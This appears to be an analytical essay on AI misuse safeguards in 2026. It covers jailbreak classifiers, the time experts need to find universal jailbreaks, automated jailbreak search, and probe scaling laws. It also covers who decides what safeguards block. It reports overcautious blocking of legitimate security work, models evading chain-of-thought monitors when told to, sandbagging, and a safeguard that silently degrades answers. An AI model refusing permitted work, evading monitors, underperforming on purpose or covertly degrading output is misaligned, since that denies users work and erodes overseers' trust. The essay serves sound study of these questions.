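*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a broader claim with weaker support. It concludes that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails, whatever kind of AI system they protect. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. NIST announced the result on June 9, 2026.

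Vassilev's proof addresses whether a checker can verify certain true statements about forbidden prompts. Those statements concern the length of the computer programs that could produce a prompt, and have no evident connection with whether the prompt is harmful. He doesn't show how failing to verify such a statement would let a harmful request through. His conclusion also can't be true of every filter, because a filter that refused all prompts would be useless but impossible to jailbreak. Ball and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the filter to let harmless prompts pass.

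### Steps that each look harmless

Some attackers may not need a jailbreak. A harmful project can consist of steps that each look ordinary, and a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may never have enough information to flag it. Anthropic accepts part of this argument in a July account of Fable 5's safeguards. It says that legitimate and harmful versions of high-risk security work, such as testing whether an intruder could break into a network, differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and the text of a request rarely proves either.

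Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report that led to the export controls. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the requests in the report were defensive and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing software.

Splitting a project into steps helps an attacker only if every necessary step can pass as harmless. If one can't, the attacker still needs a jailbreak for that step, and a jailbreak that works on one task may not work on the next. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks scores broad techniques higher, partly because they are more likely to work on every step of an attack.

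The main reply is to monitor a user's whole history, since weak signs can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and that such a user's conversations are twice as likely as anyone else's to be of a certain kind. One conversation of that kind raises the chance that a user is planning an attack to only about 2 in 100,000. Ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the chance to about 1%. After 17, the chance is about 57%.

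This method also intrudes on users' privacy. On the same numbers, if the developer investigates people after ten conversations, about 99 of every 100 will be innocent. If it waits for 17, it has to store and analyse much longer records about everyone. The calculation also overstates the method's accuracy because it treats each conversation as independent evidence. A security professional might produce all 17 in a normal week's work.

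With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data. It says the change lets it study and stop jailbreaks but "carries real costs for us with customers", presumably because many businesses don't want another company storing their confidential work. If Anthropic deleted the records after 30 days, it would never have more than a third of a project that someone spread evenly over 90 days. A developer also can't see what the same person asks another developer's model.

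### What the delay is worth

Of the researchers cited here, Moussouris comes closest to arguing that safeguards aren't worth having if attackers eventually get through. In July 2026 she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that block defenders and waste computing. She argues that software flaws still exist when a model refuses to find them, and that attackers keep looking with other tools. Her argument is strong for flaws that somebody could repair, but much weaker for biological weapons, where blocking a question doesn't leave a software flaw unrepaired. She also wants defenders to have broad access, which is compatible with restricting what everyone else can do.

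The other conclusion is that safeguards provide time for other defences. Crume calls the battle a losing one but says this "doesn't mean that it's not worth fighting". Vassilev also gives advice that is sensible whether or not his proof holds. He wants developers to keep searching for new attacks, updating their guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. His aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

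The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Anthropic illustrates this in its grading scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. A safeguard that had held until defenders repaired their systems would have prevented most of the harm it was meant to prevent, even if someone broke it the following day.

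There is some evidence that defenders use the delay. Schneier writes that organisations with early access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model found and patched many flaws in their own software. But he expects the lead to be short, with other frontier models no more than a few months behind and openly available ones less than a year behind. A developer that guards each new model could renew that lead with every release, but the delay would still have to be long enough for defenders to make their repairs. Schneier also wants governments to use the time to agree on limits for AI companies, but he doubts they will, because no existing institution could impose those limits worldwide.

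## Who should decide what a safeguard blocks

Even within one country, people disagree about who should set limits on AI companies. Nobody in authority wants a model to give the public instructions for making a nerve agent, but disputes arise when a customer considers a use lawful and necessary and the developer's safeguards block it. In 2026 that customer was the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, so many of the arguments concern military use.

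### Leaving it to the elected government

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says it is undemocratic for any company to try to "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). He doesn't oppose safeguards as such but wants them "tuned for military applications".

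Michael's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein accepts this part of the case, although he criticises the Pentagon's conduct. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), he writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. Michael also made a practical argument, telling Pirate Wires that he "can't know every exception for a three-million-person department" and so wanted all lawful uses cleared in advance.

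Officials also worry about depending on a company that can alter its product. According to Fortune (2026), Michael has suggested that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. In June, President Trump made this concern official policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Read literally, the order covers classifiers that block requests. It could also delay the quick fixes developers rely on when someone finds a jailbreak.

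If officials decide what a safeguard blocks, safeguards on government use change with the people in office, so one president may loosen them and the next may tighten them. The argument for letting officials decide is that this is how a democracy should work.

The main difficulty is the word "lawful", because a department that promises to use a model only lawfully is partly promising to follow rules it writes itself. Michael appeals to Congress, but DefenseScoop (2026) points out that US policy on military AI relies largely on the Pentagon's own guidance, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon can change that guidance, as Rozenshtein noted on the Lawfare podcast. On surveillance, Patrick Toomey of the ACLU, a civil liberties group, says privacy laws lag "decades behind" the government's ability to exploit people's data with AI.

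### Letting the developer refuse

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the Department of War makes military decisions. But in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

Amodei's main reason for refusing the weapons is that current models are too unreliable. A developer has a good claim to be heard on this, because it has tested the model more than any customer. Amodei doesn't rule out such weapons forever, and he offered to help make them more reliable. If reliability were his only concern, the refusal should end once tests showed the models were reliable enough, but he also wants people to settle who would be accountable for a drone army controlled by a handful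 of commanders.

The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argues that AI can now assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which lawmakers did not foresee. Anthropic may notice such a change before Congress does, but how much surveillance a democracy should allow is a question of rights, on which the company has no special expertise. Amodei seems to feel this problem too. When an interviewer asked in 2025 who had elected him, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune (2025).

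On legitimacy, Amodei replies in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that a private company can choose what to sell and the government can buy from someone else. He also says the two exceptions affect only 1% or 2% of what the department wants to do. The reply is sound, but it exposes the biggest weakness in his position. The more easily the government can buy elsewhere, the less a refusal interferes with its authority, but the less it prevents. Anthropic can keep Claude out of mass surveillance, for example, without stopping the surveillance. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept the department's terms, which limited Anthropic's bargaining power.

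A developer's refusal can outlast a change of government, but it depends on the company's leaders and finances. Letting developers decide what to refuse also protects refusals that Anthropic's admirers might dislike. Rozenshtein imagines a new president in 2029 whose supplier, xAI, won't support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks the president should be free to drop xAI, just as the Pentagon should be free to drop Anthropic.

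Michael and Amodei both say that Congress should make the rules, but they disagree about what should happen until it does. Michael thinks the military may do whatever the law allows, while Amodei thinks a supplier may withhold its product from uses that the law has not yet been updated to address.

### Putting it in law

Rozenshtein wants Congress to end that uncertainty. He argues that only legislation can create limits that "survive a change of AI supplier or the White House's occupant". Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the terms for military AI have "no durability beyond the next change in political winds". OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon set three limits on use, but Duffy found that the company could enforce them only by ending the contract. The digital rights group EFF also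 argues, in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), that Congress has left people "reliant on the whims of private companies".

Supporters of legislation propose different rules. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, and what companies must build into them or leave out. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive branch obtain congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wants binding rules that would require developers to test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail.

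A safeguard written into law should be harder to change when priorities shift, whether the rule is good or bad. Congress could also prohibit a restriction, which would then be just as hard for developers to bring back.

The biggest objection is that Congress may act too late or not at all. The National Law Review expects gridlock to remain a real possibility even after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. The president can veto bills, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats disagree about what to pass. CBS News' interviewer suggested to Amodei that Congress will never catch up if AI keeps advancing this fast. He replied that it needs to catch up only once, because there are few important questions. This is plausible for surveillance and weapons, where a law can ban a use without describing the technology, but less so for classifiers, which developers may have to adjust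 for every new model.

### Keeping the rules flexible

Opponents of binding rules worry that laws will slow useful work and preserve bad technical decisions. The Trump administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, according to the National Law Review, and it often argues for speed. In NSPM-11, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026) that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as people intend. Both were discussing the government's own use of AI. Anyone who applies their argument to rules for developers must show that delay would do more harm than the misuse those rules prevent. That may be true of rules that limit help with routine coding, but it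 is much harder to show for rules that limit help with a pandemic agent.

Fable 5's biology classifier is better evidence for this view. If a law had required the original version, Anthropic could not have loosened it in August without a change in the law. Legislators would also have struggled to say which jailbreaks should trigger government action, because governments had no agreed standard for this, as Anthropic pointed out in June.

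Some critics also suspect that developers want rules for selfish reasons. Axios predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Whatever Amodei's motives, compulsory audits could favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers.

A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring tests and setting standards for the results while leaving classifier design to engineers. The tests would still cost money and could delay releases, and legislators could choose the wrong standard.

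Without binding rules, a developer can quickly repair or abandon a safeguard when priorities change. The government can also intervene without a detailed law on AI safeguards. Anthropic says the letter imposing export controls on Fable 5 gave no specific details of the government's security concern. The company had no published standard to meet. Opponents of binding rules therefore need to explain how they would prevent arbitrary orders as well as bad laws.

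### How politics reaches a safeguard

The more a safeguard depends on someone's discretion, the more politically fragile it is. It is very fragile if one official or executive can tighten or weaken it without showing that the danger has changed or getting anyone else's consent. Some fragility is useful, because the discretion that lets a company drop a good safeguard also lets it correct a bad one.

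The government can influence safeguards through the terms on which it buys AI. In his January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as a threat to companies that want to limit government use. Purchasing terms can also add restrictions. NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies to use AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a 2025 order against federal use of models with "ideological biases". These terms apply directly only to what the government buys, so a developer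 willing to maintain separate versions can keep stricter safeguards on its public products.

Export and licensing orders can affect everyone who uses a model. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone. The government worked with the company on the stricter filter that followed. A licensing system would give officials similar power over each release, which they could use to demand stronger safeguards or to approve a model with weak ones. But it could also give developers published criteria and time to meet them.

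A government can also repeal or delay rules. Days after taking office in January 2025, Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. While a government delays a rule, developers can keep relying on their own voluntary promises. Priorities can also change without an election. The Arms Control Association describes Trump's June 2026 directives as containing restrictions that his earlier ones had avoided.

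Pressure can lead a company to drop a promise even if no rule changes. Amodei says the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to remove its safeguards. Such threats are more effective when competitors have already accepted the government's terms. Politicians can also press companies to do more. House Democratic leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The companies have an extra reason to cooperate because Democrats will gain subpoena power in January 2027.

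Changes to the bodies that test models affect safeguards less directly. Frontier safety frameworks link safeguards to test results, so the choice of tests can influence which protections a developer adds. Outside testers can also challenge a company's claims about its safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and found them extraordinarily strong. If the government cut CAISI's staff or narrowed its remit, the public would have less reason to trust such claims, even if the classifiers stayed the same. Congress could instead give testers more authority. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed independent audits before release and enforceable safety standards from NIST.

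## Whether rising capability helps attackers or defenders more

The developer will probably replace the model behind a safeguard with a stronger one within a year, no matter who decides what the safeguard blocks. A stronger model helps attackers because it can do more harm once someone gets past its safeguards, but it also helps defenders by giving developers better classifiers and better examples to train them on. It can also help people search for jailbreaks, whether to use them or fix them, and it may become easier or harder for monitoring systems to read, so these last two effects could favour either side.

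### What a jailbreak is worth

Growth in possible harm is the easiest effect to document. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 advanced systems over two years for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. Two years later, the best models completed half of them, and one had solved tasks that normally need a specialist with over ten years' experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026, AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

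In biology, the institute compared non-experts who used a frontier model with others who had only the internet. The first group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with the model would have. Following a protocol takes equipment and skill, but the institute also says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

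Jailbreaking tends to make a model's answers worse, which has given developers some extra protection, but that protection is shrinking. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. They recommend that safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of performance. If jailbroken answers are nearly as good as an unguarded model's, safeguards would help only by delaying each answer in the model of an attacker that Clymer and colleagues use.

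Attackers benefit when models become more capable and when jailbreaking removes less of that capability, and the two effects multiply. For example, an older model might score 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge and a newer one 80 (both scores are invented). If jailbreaking lowers the older model's score by 33.1% and the newer one's by 7.7%, the jailbroken models score about 33 and 74. The newer model's original score is 60% higher than the older one's, but its jailbroken score is more than twice as high.

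### Forty times the effort

The best safeguards have also become much harder to break, at least by one measure. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes of expert time on one model and just over seven hours on another released six months later, according to the trends report.

That 40-fold difference is partly because the first attack was already public, while the second had to be invented. If nobody had published the first attack, the older model might have taken much longer to break.

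The institute doesn't name the two models in its trends report either, so they may come from different companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work, Xander Davies said that the latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak, so models of roughly the same age can differ tenfold. If the institute's two models came from different companies, some of the 40-fold gap between them may have nothing to do with progress over time.

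A third problem is that the figure may be too low. Davies said his team has built more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress, so the experts who spent seven hours on the second model may have been better equipped than those who spent ten minutes on the first. He called time "a pretty rough metric". The comparison is good evidence that at least one developer's biological safeguards had become hard to break by 2025, but it does not reliably show how quickly they improved.

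UK AISI's posts up to late October 2026 include no second edition of the trends report, so the newer evidence comes from tests of individual models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with its strongest set of safeguards, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including scenarios where the model carries out many steps by itself.

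Penligent, a security vendor, reports from the system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Jailbreaking did not appear to lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it was told about, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These results show that in 2026 a skilled team could still defeat a leading developer's cyber safeguards in less than a working day. They concern cyberattacks, so they can't extend the biological trend in either direction.

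Evidence on the newest models also depends on politics. According to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express, UK AISI stated in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Without renewed access, outsiders would have found it harder to tell whether safeguards were keeping up.

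### Whether investment explains the gains

Davies attributes the gains in safeguards to "effort and investment". Companies added classifiers and new kinds of safety training, and they worked harder at finding and fixing jailbreaks. When he started this work, some people expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to refuse harmful requests whatever the wording. He sees no evidence yet that better understanding has been the main cause of progress.

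In his best example, his team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Capability can't explain this 30-fold difference, because the model was equally capable in both tests.

This shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily more robust. It is weaker evidence that investment explains the whole difference, because biology may also be easier to defend. The institute points out that a developer can block a category more safely when it has few legitimate uses. Hardly anyone needs help making a pathogen more dangerous, but millions need help with code. A company that spent as much on cyber safeguards as on biological ones might therefore get less for its money.

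The example also can't show how much greater capability makes investment in safeguards more effective. A developer may use a strong model to write training examples for its biology classifier, and the same budget might have achieved less with a weak one. To separate the effect of capability from that of investment, a developer would have to spend equally on safeguards for a weak model and a strong one, then have the same team attack both.

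The closest thing to such a test is a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked a range of models. The institute compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but the R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA score accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. Even this may overstate the benefit of capability, because companies with the strongest models may also spend the most on protecting them. But Davies called GPQA a flawed benchmark, and imprecise measures usually make a correlation look weaker than it is.

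Later results fit his explanation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques for robustness, though Astra is also more capable than its predecessor, which may also have contributed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold, a difference that capability alone can hardly explain.

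Investment is the better-supported explanation, so a company that stops paying for safeguards can't expect its next model to make up for the lost spending. The next model may even be easier to attack if the classifiers around it stay the same.

### Automating the search for jailbreaks

Attackers and defenders can both automate the search for weaknesses. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers search on a much larger scale. According to the system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the company dedicated over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to finding universal jailbreaks automatically, and planned to keep searching for as long as the model was in use. UK AISI nonetheless found its own jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch.

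Automation doesn't require a capable model, since a simple program can make many attempts. These examples therefore show that both sides gain from computing power, but only suggest that they gain from smarter models. Google's work with AlphaEvolve, which helped with both probes and attacks, is more direct evidence.

A small calculation helps to show who would benefit if better models improved both searches. Let K be the number of separate weaknesses in a set of safeguards, d the chance that the developer finds and fixes any one of them, and a the chance that an attacker finds it. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one weakness the developer missed is

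1 − [1 − a(1 − d)]ᴷ.

If a model has 20 weaknesses, and the developer has a 90% chance of finding each one while an attacker independently has a 10% chance, the attacker has about an 18% chance of finding at least one that the developer missed. If both sides then use a better model that raises their chances to 95% and 20%, the result is still about 18%, because the developer misses half as many weaknesses and the attacker is twice as likely to find each one. If the new model also has 30 weaknesses instead of 20, perhaps because it handles more languages and tools, the attacker's chance of success rises to about 26%.

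Assuming independence probably makes this too pessimistic about ordinary attackers. Attackers who use the same search methods as the developer will tend to find the same weaknesses, and the developer can search before release. An expert with an original method is more dangerous, and UK AISI's red team has repeatedly shown that such experts exist. Better search tools may therefore protect a model well against amateurs but less well against a well-resourced group.

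### Probes improve as models grow

Defenders have a clearer advantage in linear probes, which read a model's activations. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), Wu of the University of Washington and Wei of Anthropic asked whether a developer could predict how well a probe would work on a larger model before training it. They trained probes on 20 open-weight models from five families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and varied the number of labelled training examples for each model from 32 to a million.

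Existing collections of examples were too small or too easy for this, so the researchers built six new ones. Each collection covers one task, such as telling true statements from false ones or recognising harmful requests, either on their own or inside a jailbreak. The examples come in pairs that are identical except for the words that decide the answer. In one pair, the harmful version asks which printer makes passable banknotes at home, and the harmless version asks about stage money. A probe can't do well on such pairs just by detecting a suspicious topic.

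Wu and Wei measured the probability that a probe would score a random example of the kind it should flag above a random example it should not. They called the shortfall from a perfect score the probe's error, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With a million labels, the error followed a power law,

E(N) = A × N^−α,

where N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants that differ between families and tasks. For Qwen2.5 models judging true and false statements, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. The error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest, or by about 14% with each doubling in size.

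The rate of improvement varied widely between families. The last column below follows from the rates Wu and Wei report for the same task.

| Model family | Error after each doubling in size, as a share of the previous error | Growth in size needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | about 6 times |
| Gemma-4 | 79% | about 8 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 86% | about 23 times |
| OLMo-3 | 89% | about 60 times |
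| Ministral-3 | 93% | several hundred times |

The rates for Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 are less certain than the others because they rest on three and two models, respectively. Still, the error fell as model size increased in every family, on every task, and with both probe designs Wu and Wei tried, including the one from *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

Larger models also needed fewer labels. Wu and Wei fitted the error with D labels as

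E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N),

where B is another constant, equal to 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on the true-or-false task. With 10,000 labels, this gives an error of about 0.14 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.08 for one with 72 billion. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the smallest needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best possible error, and the largest needed only 240. That could matter in an emergency, because a developer facing a new kind of misuse may have few examples to learn from.

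When fitted only on a family's smaller models, the formulas also predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the last two models came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

These results are limited evidence about attackers. Wu and Wei fitted their main results on base models, which haven't had the safety training and other training that turn them into products. A smaller check on Qwen2.5 models with that training gave a similar slope and lower errors, but it covered only the true-or-false task and the simpler probe. The largest commercial models may also have far more than 72 billion parameters, and size is only one source of capability.

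The jailbreak examples are a more serious limit. They came from a fixed set of 261 formats, nearly all of them public templates, and nobody changed them after seeing how the probe responded, as a real attacker would. The error measure also averages performance over all possible thresholds, whereas a filter on live traffic has to keep its false positive rate very low. At that low rate, two probes with the same average error can miss very different shares of attacks. Wu and Wei's results are good evidence that larger models give probes more usable information, but they don't measure how long a probe would withstand someone trying to fool it.

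### What monitors can still read

Besides activations, monitors can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, called a chain of thought. Developers use other AI systems to check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where they were told to try.

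A developer's choice of design, as well as rising capability, can make a model's reasoning less readable. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm over Astra's looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. They mainly feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Competition makes such a standard hard to keep voluntarily if the less readable design is also cheaper to run.

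Losing access to a model's written reasoning would matter most for misuse safeguards when a harmful project consists of innocent-looking steps. A classifier can judge a request for a nerve agent from the question and answer alone, but it may need the model's reasoning to tell what a long series of programming tasks is for.

A monitor can also fail because it is less capable than the model it monitors. UK AISI warns that an attacker could communicate with a strong model in a language that a weaker monitor can't interpret. Upgrading only the model would then weaken the safeguards. A probe has an advantage because it uses the guarded model's own internal activations, but that may not be enough for complicated tasks.

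UK AISI found evidence of this while studying sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Sandbagging can lead a developer to underestimate a model and release it with safeguards that are too weak. In small models, probes detected sandbagging well at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read the text did worse as tasks became harder. When the institute told a larger model to sandbag on a complex task that required outside tools, both methods became less accurate. The institute had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to. The drop in accuracy is still a reason not to extend Wu and Wei's curves to long tasks, since they tested their probes on individual texts.

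### Which side gains faster

Wu and Wei's formula gives a rough idea of how quickly probes would have to improve to offset growing harm. If the number of attacks a probe misses falls in proportion to its error, which is a generous assumption, the probe would miss 14% fewer attacks each time a Qwen2.5 model doubled in size. Total harm would fall only if the average harm per missed attack grew by less than 16% with each doubling. At the probes' faster rate of improvement on Qwen3.5, the limit would be about 32%.

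These limits look low for hacking, where the length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. Completing a task twice as long doesn't necessarily do twice the damage, and parameter counts don't double on the same schedule. But a developer would be taking a risk by relying on probes to improve by themselves as the model grows.

Deliberate work on safeguards can achieve more. OpenAI's failure rate fell from 41% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with Astra, which would offset a more than fourfold increase in the harm from each successful attack. That holds only if real attacks resemble OpenAI's tests, and attackers will look for attacks that don't.

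The gains also reach the two sides at different times. From the day a new model is released, anyone who can jailbreak it can use its abilities, but its developer keeps finding and repairing weaknesses for months. Strong safeguards can still give defenders more time, which UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer lasts only until someone else can build a model with the same abilities and release it with weaker safeguards, and the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly.

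## Whether a classifier can tell defensive work from an attack

Defenders can use that extra time only if the safeguards don't block their work. A security team looking for weaknesses in its own network often needs the same help as an attacker planning to break into it. If both send the same request, a classifier that uses only the text of the request has to block both or neither. Only the security team has the network owner's permission, but an attacker can falsely claim to have it, so the classifier can't rely on that claim.

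In biology, too, beneficial research can look like preparation for an attack. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A person planning harm can describe a dangerous project as such research, and Anthropic says sophisticated actors know how to do this.

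### Four categories of security work

Anthropic trained its security classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to sort requests into four categories, according to how much the work helps attackers compared with defenders. The examples below come from the list Anthropic published after restoring the model in July.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Defacing a website | Block |
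| High-risk dual use | Testing whether an intruder could break into a company's network | Block, even for legitimate testers |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services a company exposes to the public internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging ordinary code | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

Some similar tasks fall into opposite categories. Working out what malicious software does is classed as benign, because defenders have to do it after an attack, but debugging it is prohibited, even though both requests may include the same code. Some techniques that defenders regularly use are also prohibited, such as checking whether an attack would escape detection. Anthropic blocks these techniques because it thinks attackers would gain far more from them than defenders would.

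Anthropic blocks high-risk work without trying to judge intent. It accepts that security professionals do this work every day but says the block will stay "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". When Fable 5 refuses a legitimate network test, its classifier is working as designed, so a count of classifier mistakes would leave out much of the disruption to defenders.

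Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models can also find, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to repair. It wants to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. This boundary moves as competing models improve, so a request that was high-risk in June may be low-risk by December. The boundary is also hard to apply, because a programmer who asks for a scan can't know beforehand whether it will find an easy flaw or a very obscure one.

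### What the safety margin cost

Fable 5's safety margin in security comes mostly from blocking a large fraction of low-risk requests. A wide margin helps against jailbreaks because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin wider than in any earlier launch so that it could release the model's other abilities quickly. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch but still expected the classifiers to frustrate users.

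The margin made the model hard to misuse in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic found that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive security tasks when testers did not try to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single requests, both directly and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. These results are encouraging about stopping attackers, but they don't show whether the classifiers allow defensive work, because a classifier that blocked every security question would have scored just as well.

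At launch, a blocked request went to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, and the product told the user about the switch. The fallback model's answer may be just as good for a simple question, but a specialist who chose Fable 5 for a task that Opus 4.8 can't do loses much more.

Anthropic's launch figure, that safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, doesn't show which users are most affected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security staff and biologists account for 4% of sessions, and that the safeguards trigger in 80% of their sessions and 1.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate would be about 4.6%, within Anthropic's figure, but the model would be nearly useless to those specialists.

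Early complaints fit that pattern. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking the model to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist at Understanding AI describes asking "What is protein?" and getting the weaker model. The same question got a normal answer the next day.

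These are anecdotes from the first days after launch, and people rarely post about a request that worked. But in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates across the leading models.

Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in security for Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the drop to the company now allowing the model to look for software flaws, though not to write code to exploit them. That part of the drop reflects a decision to accept more risk, and is little evidence of whether the classifier has become better at telling defenders from attackers.

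### The answers that got worse without notice

The loudest complaints in June were about a safeguard described on page 13 of Fable 5's system card. Anthropic said it would subtly lower the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. The change would "not be visible to the user". According to Understanding AI, the company apparently feared that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models.

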